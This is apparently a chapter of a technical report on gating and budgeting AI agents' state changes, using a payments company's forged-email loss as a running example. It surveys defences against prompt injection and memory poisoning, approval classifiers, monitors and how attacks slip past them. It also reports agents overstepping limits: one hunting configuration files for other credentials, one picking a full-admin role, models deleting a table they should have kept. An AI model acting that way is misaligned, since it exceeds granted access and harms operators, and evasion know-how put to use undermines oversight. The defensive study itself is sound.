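With complete records, the payments company could trace the $40,000 back to a forged email, but the money would still be gone. To prevent the loss, the company needs a write gate, a check that must pass before a state change takes effect. From strictest to loosest, an operator can remove the agent's ability to make the change, make the change reversible, hold it in a staging area, check it against a fixed rule, or ask a person to approve it. A change's rank determines which of these it needs, and a high-ranking change may need several.

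### Taking away the power

The surest protection is a credential that can't make the change, because it works even when an attacker has misled the model. If the credential behind the PocketOS deletion had lacked permission to delete storage volumes, Railway would have rejected the call. The payments company can ask its bank for a token that pays invoices but can't set up standing orders, and give the agent an accounting login that can't edit approval limits. Where a service offers only one login, with full permissions, the company can keep it in the harness, outside the model's reach, and give the model a narrow tool that marks one invoice as paid.

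An agent's access includes every credential it can find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Agents can also request more access than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a cloud role with full administrative control, which an automatic check blocked.

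Users widen permissions too, usually to avoid interruptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can.

Narrow credentials can't remove a power that the job requires. The payments agent has to be able to pay, so the company needs other protection against wrong payments.

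### Making the change reversible

Delayed deletion is a simple way to make a dangerous action reversible. The agent's delete tool moves a file to a holding area, and a separate job erases it 30 days later, using a credential the agent doesn't have. Keeping old versions of every memory note makes changes to memory reversible too. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, list the ability to roll memory back as one of five requirements for governing it. They also point out that restoring an old version can bring back something a person has asked the operator to erase.

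Ordinary version control does not always restore enough for work to continue after an agent's mistake. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five failures of coding agents, undid each one and checked whether the work could continue. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, partly because they ignore untracked files, and work could not continue in any of the 15 trials. When Git's clean command was added, work could continue in 12 trials. The other three failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions.

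Someone also has to decide to undo the change. Wu and colleagues, who audited SABER's scoring, also tested YoloFS, a system that shows a coding agent a summary of its file changes after each command. In 102 tasks, a tool secretly damaged a file. The agent reverted changes in 66 of them, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reverted nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

### Holding changes in a staging area

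A staging area delays changes until the agent has finished, so there is less to undo. Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, treats a whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. It sits where the harness runs tool calls and works in three steps:

1. While the agent works, Cordon puts file changes and deletions in a private copy of the workspace, which the agent sees as if it were the real one. Emails, network requests and other outside actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each change was based on.
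2. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks all the changes together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. One rule stops information derived from a secret from reaching an unauthorised destination. Another stops untrusted text from justifying a sensitive change.
3. If the changes pass, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. If they fail, it discards the private copy and cancels the outbox.

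Checking the whole task matters because each step can look harmless on its own. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending updates are both routine, but together they could expose the key.

In a test of 45 tasks with several tool calls each, an unprotected agent made a prohibited change every time. Imitations of existing defences, such as tool rules, sandboxes and output filters, prevented 14 of these changes, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon prevented all 45. The test was favourable to Cordon because its developers designed the tasks around the risks it checks for. They didn't test harmless versions of the tasks, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. On two standard benchmarks of ordinary work, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

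Staging can't cover everything. Once the outbox releases an email, Cordon can't recall it. If a plugin changes something Cordon can't observe, Cordon can only block the plugin or record that it ran. Staging also works poorly when the agent needs a real response, such as a payment confirmation, before it can continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects it can and compensates for the rest if the task fails. Compensating for a payment might mean asking for a refund, which the recipient can refuse.

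Another limit is that Cordon starts a new transaction for each task, so in the wrong bank account example, Monday's note and Friday's payment would belong to different transactions. If the note passed Monday's check, Friday's check would also need a record that the note came from an outside email.

### Checking what a memory may justify

A fixed rule can stop some bad payments without a model or a person. For example, the harness could refuse to pay any account that differs from the one in the supplier's record. Such rules are useful because many tools run any correctly formatted request, even one that the operator's policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a paper on these silent violations, reports that fixed checks before each call significantly improved agents' success at their tasks by preventing forbidden changes, for example to bookings.

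Memory needs a more flexible rule, because an agent that refused to store anything from outside the company would lose most of what it learns about suppliers. The agent can instead store outside content with an authority label, which specifies what the content may be used to justify. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a design in which an agent can store and read text from an untrusted source but can't use it to justify a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data.

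When the agent saves an entry, a monitor outside the model labels it by the channel it came through. Content from the user or an approved tool may justify actions. The agent's own notes may inform its answers but not justify actions, and outside content has no authority.

As in the transfer records, the label stays with the content when a model rewrites it. If a trusted tool receives untrusted text, its output is untrusted too.

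Before a consequential action, the monitor makes the following checks:

1. It identifies the value that matters for security, such as the account that will receive a payment.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that support this value. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. If there are some, it counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the value, and allows the action if there are at least two.
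4. Otherwise, it allows the action only if the user has approved this exact action. The approval works once and covers one tool, account and amount.

On Friday, the monitor would find that the account number came from an untrusted note and that no trusted source confirmed it. The monitor would then hold the payment until an employee approved the account. The agent's note about an earlier payment would not count as a second source, because it comes from the same email. Two databases that copy from each other would not count as independent sources either.

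Louck reproduced four published memory attacks on eight models. None of 1,152 attempts succeeded with the monitor, compared with 38.2% without a defence. The agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks both with the monitor and without a defence. A language model that judged whether memories looked malicious let through 12.0% of the attacks, and a defence that tracked how entries were derived let through 19.6%. In another test, a judge strict enough to stop every disguised attack also blocked every legitimate action.

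Without the design's labels, attacks succeeded as often as against an undefended agent. Without the two-source rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks instead of 96%. The design also worked with Mem0, a widely used memory product that rewrites what it stores. None of 96 attacks succeeded there, compared with half of those on the undefended agent.

The zeros follow mostly from how the tests worked. An attack counted as successful if untrusted content caused a consequential action, which the rule forbids, and the test software always labelled sources correctly. The results are good evidence that the rule still works when attacks are reworded or disguised, but weak evidence that it would work at a real company, where someone might add an insecure tool to the trusted list.

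The defended agent succeeds on harmless tasks as often as the undefended one, but it always needs a person's approval for legitimate actions that rely only on untrusted information, which the undefended agent carried out automatically. When a supplier really changes banks, the only evidence is often an email, so an employee would have to confirm nearly every change. The company also has to decide which values need checking. Invoice amounts come from outside too, and if they need two trusted sources, every payment will require something like a matching purchase order and delivery record.

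The monitor can't detect when a trusted source is wrong. If an employee believes a forged letter and gives the agent the wrong account number, no untrusted memory supports that number, so the monitor allows the payment at the second step. The same happens if an attacker takes over a trusted supplier portal. Louck argues that requiring two sources limits the damage from one compromised source, but the algorithm requires them only when an untrusted memory is involved. The company could close this gap for bank accounts by always requiring a second source.

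The monitor also has to trace a value to the memory it came from. It can miss an account number that the model assembles from fragments in several notes. And it doesn't stop untrusted memories from distorting an agent's answers, which matters if an employee acts on those answers.

### Asking a person

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 97% of its permission requests, according to the company. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

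The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. People who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, which may explain some of the drop over time. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that a person who clicks "approve" has read the request.

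An employee who only has to click a button to confirm the payments company's account changes could easily let a wrong account through. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people pay more attention to questions that give them something to think about. A better check would have the employee call the supplier on a phone number already on file and type in the account number they hear. The harness can then compare that account number with the one in the proposed change.

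### Automatic approval

In auto mode, Claude Code sends most risky actions to a classifier instead of a person. The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach it directly. A fast first pass flags 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second pass examines only the flagged calls and reduces false alarms to 0.4%.

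Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test, and Anthropic has published several of its own:

| Approver | Harmful cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 showings of a dangerous command | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
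| Auto mode, after improvements | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |
| Auto mode, independent test | 128 DevOps scenarios with ambiguous permissions | 81% |

The classifier's 17% miss rate is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures for ordinary mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a vague request to clean up a code submission as permission to overwrite the project's history.

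Many risky changes in the independent test never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows file edits inside the project folder without checking them. Anthropic's reason is that users can review such edits through version control. But if the payments agent kept its memory in that folder, it could save a false note without any check.

A classifier with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would wrongly block about 480 of the payments agent's 120,000 daily calls if it checked them all. The disruption is limited because the agent receives the reason for each block and can usually try another way. Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

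Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 hidden-instruction attacks, each repeated ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had very few successful attacks left to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for automatic approval, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when its coding agent had full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

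### Judging effects instead of commands

Wu and colleagues built Caper, an approval system for coding agents. A command's text may not show what it will do, so Caper runs each command in a sandbox without network access before deciding whether to approve it. Caper records the files the command changes, the protected files it reads and the network connections it attempts. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the agent continues from the sandbox's new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

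On SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% without any approval and 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Of the dangerous tasks, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems.

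Caper blocked the necessary command in only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. The same approver blocked it in 61.8% of them when it was given the full conversation but no report of effects. Because only the report differed, this is strong evidence that seeing a command's effects helps an approver tell safe commands from dangerous ones. The report raised the cost on SABER only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

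The researchers ran each system once per task and didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper. A harmful program could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until later. Caper also checks only shell commands, and it can't test a bank transfer and then reverse it. But the payments company can still show its approvers what a payment would do. A warning that $40,000 is about to go to an account the company has never paid before is more useful than the name of the payment tool.

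### Choosing a check by expected harm

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the check for each call an agent makes by the call's expected harm, *r* = *pc*. Here *p* is the probability that the call is wrong, and *c* is how severe the consequence would be if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying the strictest check to every call would slow the agent and exhaust the people approving its actions.

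Suppose a search has a 5% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 0.01, while a note with bank details has a 2% chance and a consequence of 0.9. Their expected harms are

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018.

The note has 36 times the expected harm of the search at about the same price. But a system that prioritized checks by the model's uncertainty would check the search first.

CASEL chooses among six responses. In the simulation that Zhang and colleagues used to test it, they assumed how many errors each would leave:

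| Response | When CASEL can use it | Errors assumed to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Run the call directly | Any call | 100% |
| Verify it with another check | Any call | 42% |
| Try it in a sandbox | Reversible changes, or tools with a trial mode | 15% |
| Ask a person to approve it | Changes that are irreversible or can only be compensated for | 4% |
| Ask the user to clarify | Unclear requests | 5% of errors from missing information |
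| Abstain | Any call | Not tested |

Unclear requests go to the user first, and outdated information leads to a fresh check. For other calls, CASEL picks the available response *m* with the lowest value of

*J*(*m*) = *γr* + *λk* + *μq*,

where *γ* is the share of errors that remain, *k* is the computing cost and *q* is the burden on people. The weights *λ* and *μ* convert these costs to the same scale as the harm.

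The choice of weights can determine whether CASEL checks a change. In the main simulation, verifying a call carried a penalty of about 0.012. Verification would remove 58% of the note's expected harm, or about 0.010, so CASEL would save the bank details without checking them. An operator should therefore set the weights from real costs. A 2% chance of losing $40,000 is an expected loss of $800, so a phone call to the supplier that costs $5 in staff time is worth making even if it catches only one error in seven.

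In a simulation of 20-action tasks, 14.75% of tasks included a seriously harmful error when checks were assigned by uncertainty alone. CASEL reduced this to 7.02% with the same amount of computation. When CASEL could no longer match the type of check to the action's reversibility, the rate rose to 15.53%. A simpler method ranked calls by *pc* and gave the highest-ranked ones the strongest available check. Its error rate was slightly lower than CASEL's, at 5.82%, but it sent 12.6% of actions to people, compared with 8.7% for CASEL.

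These results compare methods under assumed conditions and don't predict how much harm any of them would prevent in practice. The assumption that human approval lets only 4% of errors through is especially doubtful, because Anthropic's testers let 86% of dangerous commands through. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check in the simulation, CASEL's rate of harmful tasks tripled to 21.0%.

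Another experiment limited the total expected harm from the calls that an agent could run directly in one task. With the same amount of computing, 11.82% of tasks then included serious harm, because CASEL used its checks on later, low-risk actions once the limit was reached.

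## Budgets that count possible loss instead of money spent

Zhang and colleagues tested a limit on expected harm that covered one task at a time. The payments agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, and even a good check on each session doesn't limit the total loss across them. Suppose the company lets the agent pay any confirmed supplier up to $500 without approval. If a faulty price list then makes the agent overpay every invoice by $50, each payment passes the check and the company can lose $500,000 in a day.

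The total possible loss grows fastest when one event triggers many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a company with 50 purchasing agents, each of which can place orders of up to $50,000 for its own product line. The company can tolerate $250,000 of possible losses in a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay well within that amount. Then an alert about a supplier's prices gives every agent a good reason to buy immediately. Each order is within its agent's limit, but together the orders could reach $2.5 million.

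### Charging for the loss that would remain

An irreversibility budget limits the total loss, across actions and agents, that would remain after all possible recovery. A trusted program outside the agents charges each action to the budget before the action takes effect. The charge is a high quantile of the remaining loss. At the 95% level, the loss should exceed the charge in only one case out of 20. A draft order that anyone can cancel would carry almost no charge, while a signed long-term contract for the same amount would carry a large one.

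Every action counts against three accounts: the agent's, the workflow's (the job the agent is working on) and the tenant's (the company that owns the agents). The program handles an action as follows:

1. **Reserve.** It looks up the charge *c* and checks that *reserved* + *committed* + *c* ≤ *B* for each account, where *B* is that account's budget. If any account would go over, it refuses the action. Otherwise it reserves *c* on all three accounts in a single step, so two agents can't both use the same remaining room.
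2. **Confirm.** When the action takes effect, the reserved amount becomes committed.
3. **Cancel.** If the agent abandons the action or successfully reverses it, the program returns the amount to the accounts.

The budgets refill after a set period, such as a trading day. Many ordinary spending limits add up costs after a turn has ended, but this check happens before the loss.

In the purchasing example, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler assume that the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, though sometimes much less. The 95th percentile of the remaining loss is 52% of the value. A $15,000 purchase is therefore charged at

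0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800,

and 32 such purchases fit into the $250,000 budget. The program refuses the 33rd. A cap on the orders' face value would have stopped the agents after 16. On average, the 32 purchases lose 25% of their value, or $120,000, which is 0.48 of the limit.

The agent must not set its own charge, because a hidden instruction could make it describe a non-refundable transfer as refundable. The trusted program works out the type of action from the tool's identity, the interface the call goes to and, later, the receipt. If it doesn't recognise an action, it charges the highest rate among the types that fit. In a simulation where colluding agents could label their transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and the company exceeded its loss limit in 77% of runs.

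Even an honest agent may misjudge losses that come later. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes two versions of a simulated store, only one of which lost customers when orders went unfilled. In both versions, Grok 4.7 concluded that there was no evidence of shortfalls reducing future orders. In the version where customers left, orders from the affected accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of what they would otherwise have been. This is a single example, but a charge for a memory note would have to include this kind of delayed loss.

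### What the budget does in simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the purchasing company 300 times. Routine orders used about 85% of the budget. For 50 of the 1,000 time steps, the price alert made every agent 100 times as likely to propose an order. One version of the company checked each order against the $50,000 cap and limited how often each agent could buy. The other version had both of these controls and the irreversibility budget.

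| Number of agents | Average loss with single-action checks | Average loss with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 of the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 of the limit |
| 200 | 9.7 times the limit | About 0.48 of the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit | About 0.48 of the limit |

With 50 agents, the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs under the single-action checks and in none under the budget. The researchers kept the limit at $250,000 as they added agents, so the figure of 48 reflects 20 times as many agents losing 20 times as much. It is still a realistic warning for a company that adds agents without reviewing their combined risk. The budget's result is less informative because the simulation drew its losses from the same distribution the researchers used to set the charges, so it shows that the accounting works when the charges are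 accurate.

The budget also limited the total when attackers split a large transfer into many small ones. Single-action checks let through the full $1.5 million. The budget let through $459,000 however small the pieces were, because the charge depends on the amount transferred, not the number of calls. Capping each agent's share of the budget reduced the total to $200,000.

A circuit breaker, which stops all agents once losses reach the limit, did worse. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were reported instantly, and at 2.2 times when they were reported 50 steps late. The burst of orders was over before the late reports arrived, so the circuit breaker was hardly better than no overall limit. The payments company might not learn of a wrong payment for weeks.

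The budget can also block useful work. It let through all the routine orders placed before the alert but only 14% of the orders that the alert triggered, and many of those it refused may have been good purchases. After the burst, even routine orders had to wait until the budget refilled. When one workflow misbehaved, another got 89% of its work done if each had its own smaller budget, instead of 48% with a shared one. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the work after a burst but added $75,000 of possible loss, recorded as approved.

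Raising the budget is riskier than the average loss suggests. With twice the budget, the company exceeded its limit in 33% of runs, even though losses under the original budget averaged 0.48 of the limit.

### Tolls against a fixed alternative

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tests a similar idea from insurance. Each action has a toll, and the agent starts with a reserve that the tolls run down. Chen defines the toll in the earlier theoretical paper as

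*c*(*a*) = *ρ*(*L*ₐ) − *ρ*(*L*₀),

where *L*ₐ is the total loss by a fixed date if the agent takes action *a*, and *L*₀ is the loss if it takes a safe default instead. The function *ρ* gives large losses more weight than an average would. If the result is negative, the toll is zero.

The contract fixes the safe default for each class of action in advance, so nobody can choose a risky alternative to make the toll look small. If the reserve can't cover an action's toll plus a safety margin, the gate carries out the default. Chen's seven classes would apply to the payments agent roughly like this:

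| Class | Example | Toll | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open an invoice | None | Not needed |
| Addition | Save a new note | None | Not needed |
| Reversible change | Overwrite a note | Yes | Show the change without making it |
| Destructive change | Erase a supplier's history | Yes | Record the proposal |
| Small payment | Pay an amount below a fixed cap | None | Not needed |
| Large payment | Pay an amount above the cap | Yes | Draft the payment for approval |
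| Outside commitment | Email a supplier | Yes | Ask a person |

If every estimated toll is at least as large as the true one, the true tolls of the actions that run can't add up to more than the starting reserve. Chen proves this by simple addition, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates. As in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget, an action that turns out well still reduces the reserve by its full estimated toll, so the gate may start refusing actions long before real losses reach the starting reserve.

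Exempting some classes of action from the budget creates a loophole. In one of Chen's tests, the gate counted a $500 refund as 675 units and blocked it because the reserve was 500. Ten $50 coupons gave away the same $500 but counted as zero, since each was within the cap on small payments. Chen closed the gap by adding up the amounts for each customer and counting the total *E* as 1.5 × (*E* − 50) units, which is again 675 for $500. The gate also has to count the whole group of coupons before the agent issues any, or the agent could still give away part of the money.

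Chen tried the gate on a live database with three models and two tasks, each repeated five times. With a reserve of 500, none of the 30 runs caused a loss, because the possible loss assigned to every harmful action exceeded the reserve. A reserve of 6,500 covered the 6,359 units assigned to deleting a table the agent should have kept. Both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. Because a budget large enough to cover a catastrophic action permits it, an operator still needs a write gate or a narrower credential to guard against something like the PocketOS deletion.

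Xu and colleagues found a similar limit to pricing. On synthetic data, using the record of each agent's actions reduced the average error in insurance prices from $17,700 to $569 per task. But more accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss to the insurer. The losses fell when the researchers used the same information to decide when to intervene. On 1,000 real coding sessions with assumed costs, this reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

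### Pricing the false note

Neither system would charge the payments agent for adding its false note, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler define charges only for external effects and Chen lists saving an internal note as a free addition. Chen's gate would charge a toll if the agent instead overwrote the correct account number, although the company would lose the same $40,000 either way.

Chen's formula can in principle include the loss if the fixed date falls after Friday's payment, the calculation covers what later sessions do, and the operator keeps a single account for all sessions. Chen proves that splitting an action can't lower its total toll within one account, but explicitly leaves out effects that cross sessions.

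We can roughly price the note by multiplying the chance that it is wrong, the chance that a wrong note redirects a payment, and the amount that isn't recovered. Suppose, as before, that 2% of notes with bank details are wrong, and that one $40,000 payment follows and none of it is recovered. The chance that a wrong note redirects a payment is much harder to estimate. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026), a planted entry misdirected 22 of 499 transfers (4.4%) that an agent otherwise sent correctly, and 14 of 132 (10.6%) when the agent shared its memory with a compromised agent. The agent never read the planted entries, which worked by changing the records that its search returned. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, Hermes acted on 42% of the made-up facts it had saved. The payments agent always reads its notes, so its rate could be close to 100%.

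| Chance that a wrong note redirects the payment | Expected loss | 95th percentile of loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | $35 | $0 | $700 |
| 10.6% | $85 | $0 | $1,700 |
| 42% | $336 | $0 | $6,700 |
| 100% | $800 | $0 | $16,000 |

The zeros show a serious problem with using the 95th percentile for rare harms. If a note causes a loss less than 5% of the time, the 95th percentile of its loss is zero. A company that saves 100 such notes a day would deduct nothing from its budget for any of them, even though in the last row it has an 87% chance of at least one loss. A budget for memory notes needs to use expected shortfall, the average of the worst cases, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention as an alternative while acknowledging that percentiles can add up badly.

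The amount the note should count against the budget also changes after the agent saves it. It rises when the supplier sends a large invoice and falls when an employee confirms the account. It also changes with the memory system. The attack on hospital records that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested succeeded far more often when the agent retrieved more entries. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) likewise reports that usefulness and poisoning risk respond differently to changes in how agents write, manage and retrieve memories. An amount fixed when the agent saves the note would miss these changes, just as checks at that point miss many of the delayed attacks that Gao and colleagues tested.

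*DriftGuard* (2026) suggests a way to update the estimate of possible loss. Before the agent acts, a scorer estimates whether removing a memory would prevent a harmful outcome in the current task. This resembles Chen's comparison between an action and its safe default. On Friday, the scorer could compare the payment with and without the false note and find that the note determines where $40,000 goes. It would have to repeat the comparison for each later task, because a note that is harmless when the agent answers a query can be dangerous when the agent pays an invoice.

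The most workable approach is probably to reserve part of the budget when the agent saves the note and keep it reserved until an employee confirms the account. If a session pays the account before then, the payment should count in full against the budget. The reservation also has to carry over when the budget refills each day, or one made on Monday will be gone by Friday. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, an attacker who spread transfers over three periods got 72% of them through because the budget reset each time.

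At $16,000 per note, a $250,000 budget has room for only 15 unconfirmed notes, and the agent saves about 100 a day. The budget would soon force employees to confirm accounts, which they can do with a $5 phone call. However, it might not stop the wrong payment, because an unused budget has room for six $40,000 charges before someone steps in. The phone call can prevent the first one.

### Wrong prices and shared causes

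Setting charges too low does more damage than setting them too high, because nobody notices the error until losses occur. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When they quadrupled them, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed work by value, which an operator would notice and could correct. A cautious operator should start with high charges and lower them as evidence accumulates.

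Charges that are right on an ordinary day can be too low when many losses have the same cause. In another simulation, the event that triggered the purchases also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%. For the 32 purchases in the worked example, this raises the expected loss from $120,000 to $360,000, but the charges still total $249,600. The company exceeded its limit in 59% of the simulation's runs. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the program reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay of ten steps was no better than leaving the charges unchanged.

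Adding more agents doesn't average out a shared cause. Xu and colleagues give a formula for this. If a common event happens with probability *q* and changes the average loss per agent from *m*₀ to *m*₁, then in a large group the variance of the average loss approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)²,

however many agents there are. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a day. The expected total is $100,000 whether or not the losses are connected. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about $31,000. If one event causes them all, it is about $995,000, because the company loses either nothing or $10 million.

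In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the same reasoning to agents built on the same model. They conclude that only prevention, including less reliance on a single model, reduces the shared part of the risk. Their result for irreversible harm assumes that review can't intercept the harmful action, which is true of a deletion that takes effect immediately but not of a payment held for approval. Their numbers are illustrative, so they explain the mechanism but don't measure its size.

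There is some evidence that agents act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one, agents given the same task tended to take the same outside action, but the task often called for it. In the other, which is more informative, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action. One forged email in a shared mailbox could similarly lead the payments company's sessions to take the same action.

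### Harms that don't convert to money

A leaked customer file or a day without service has no obvious price in dollars. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for separate charges for money, data, availability and legal exposure, but didn't test them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows what can go wrong with a single combined limit. The researchers set an overall limit of 10% on violations across all the fields in an agent's tool calls. The system let through every field that attackers had targeted, but its violation rate was only 2.9% because harmless fields greatly outnumbered the targeted ones. With a separate limit for each field, none of the attacks got through.

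The payments company could likewise set one budget in dollars for payments and another for the number of customer records that agents may send outside the company. It could set a budget of zero for deleting data that has no tested backup. With separate budgets, the company doesn't have to decide how many dollars a leaked record is worth, though it still has to choose each limit.

The dollar amounts are uncertain too. Insurers have no history of claims for agents' mistakes, so Xu and colleagues based their loss sizes on 31 public cases and assumed scenarios. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend starting with a cautious charge for each type of action, testing it on past records and comparing it with receipts that show how much money came back. The payments company can do this with its bank statements, but rare losses take a long time to measure. If it had 100 bank-detail notes a day and one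 in 1,000 were wrong, it would need about ten months to collect 30 examples, even if it found every one.

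## Detecting harmful changes with trained classifiers and model auditors

Even 30 wrong notes would be hard to find, because each has already passed the company's write gates and stayed within its budgets. A detector looks for such changes by scoring everything the agent does. It will miss some harmful sessions and flag some harmless ones, and if harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones by a hundred to one.

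### What detectors read

| Detector | What it reads | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Template of normal work | The order, inputs and outputs of tool calls | Once the calls are in the log |
| Rules over sequences | Types of action, approvals and times | Before a risky call, if the harness waits |
| Model auditor | The request and the agent's actions, sometimes also tool results | Before a pending action, if the harness waits |
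| Activation probe | Numbers inside the agent's own model | After each new piece of text, before the next action |

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a template from records of an agent's normal work. It sorts the agent's tools into levels by the order in which the agent usually calls them, then derives rules for how the contents of the calls should fit together. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent reads a patient's symptoms and suggests a department. Suggesting a department before reading the symptoms fails the check on order. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes that check but fails the one on content.

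The false bank note would pass the check on order, since the payments agent often reads an email and then saves a note. The check on meaning could catch it only if the template included a rule that account numbers in notes must match the supplier records. The training records also need to be clean, because the method never discards a learned relationship between tools.

An activation probe doesn't read the log at all. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, describe a probe called DART, which takes one such list, *h*, after each new piece of text. It measures how far the activations have moved in a direction, *u*, that separates harmful sessions from harmless ones:

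*A*ₜ = (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*₀) · *u*

Here *h*₀ is the list after the model has read only its standing instructions. Because *A*ₜ is a running total, several small steps towards harm can together trigger an alarm. Harmless text also shifts the activations, so the researchers removed from *u* the directions in which ordinary sessions tend to drift. In a benchmark that hides harmful instructions in otherwise normal work, this correction raised the detection rate from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model, with no false alarms. In another benchmark, where every turn advances the attack, DART detected all attacks with an average false-alarm rate of 12%.

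When *A*ₜ passes a threshold, DART adds a warning to the prompt before the agent acts again. On the benchmark where DART detected every attack, 25% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 84% without it, so an agent can read the warning and carry on. Each check took about half a second at most. However, a probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually doesn't have. Wang and colleagues tested six open models that they ran themselves. A probe for unsafe behaviour also probably wouldn't react to an agent that mistakes a wrong account number for the correct one.

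### Rules without the facts they need

A rule over a sequence can require that someone approve a deletion before the agent carries it out. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules of this type. They cover destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending information out, and changing settings or operating devices. In formal notation, the first is

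□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*)).

This means that whenever an action *a* destroys something, an approval of *a* must appear earlier in the record.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from office, banking and travel tasks. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%.

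Shah and Kathrotia cite this replay study on the gaps in ordinary logs. If the logs don't record approvals, a rule that requires approval flags every risky action, including those someone approved. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because both involve moving money. The payments agent pays an invoice in most of its sessions, so the rule about money would flag most of them.

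More specific rules, such as checking where the recipient of a payment came from, did better when the records had the information needed to apply them. The harness at the payments company would need the transfer records described earlier to apply such a rule.

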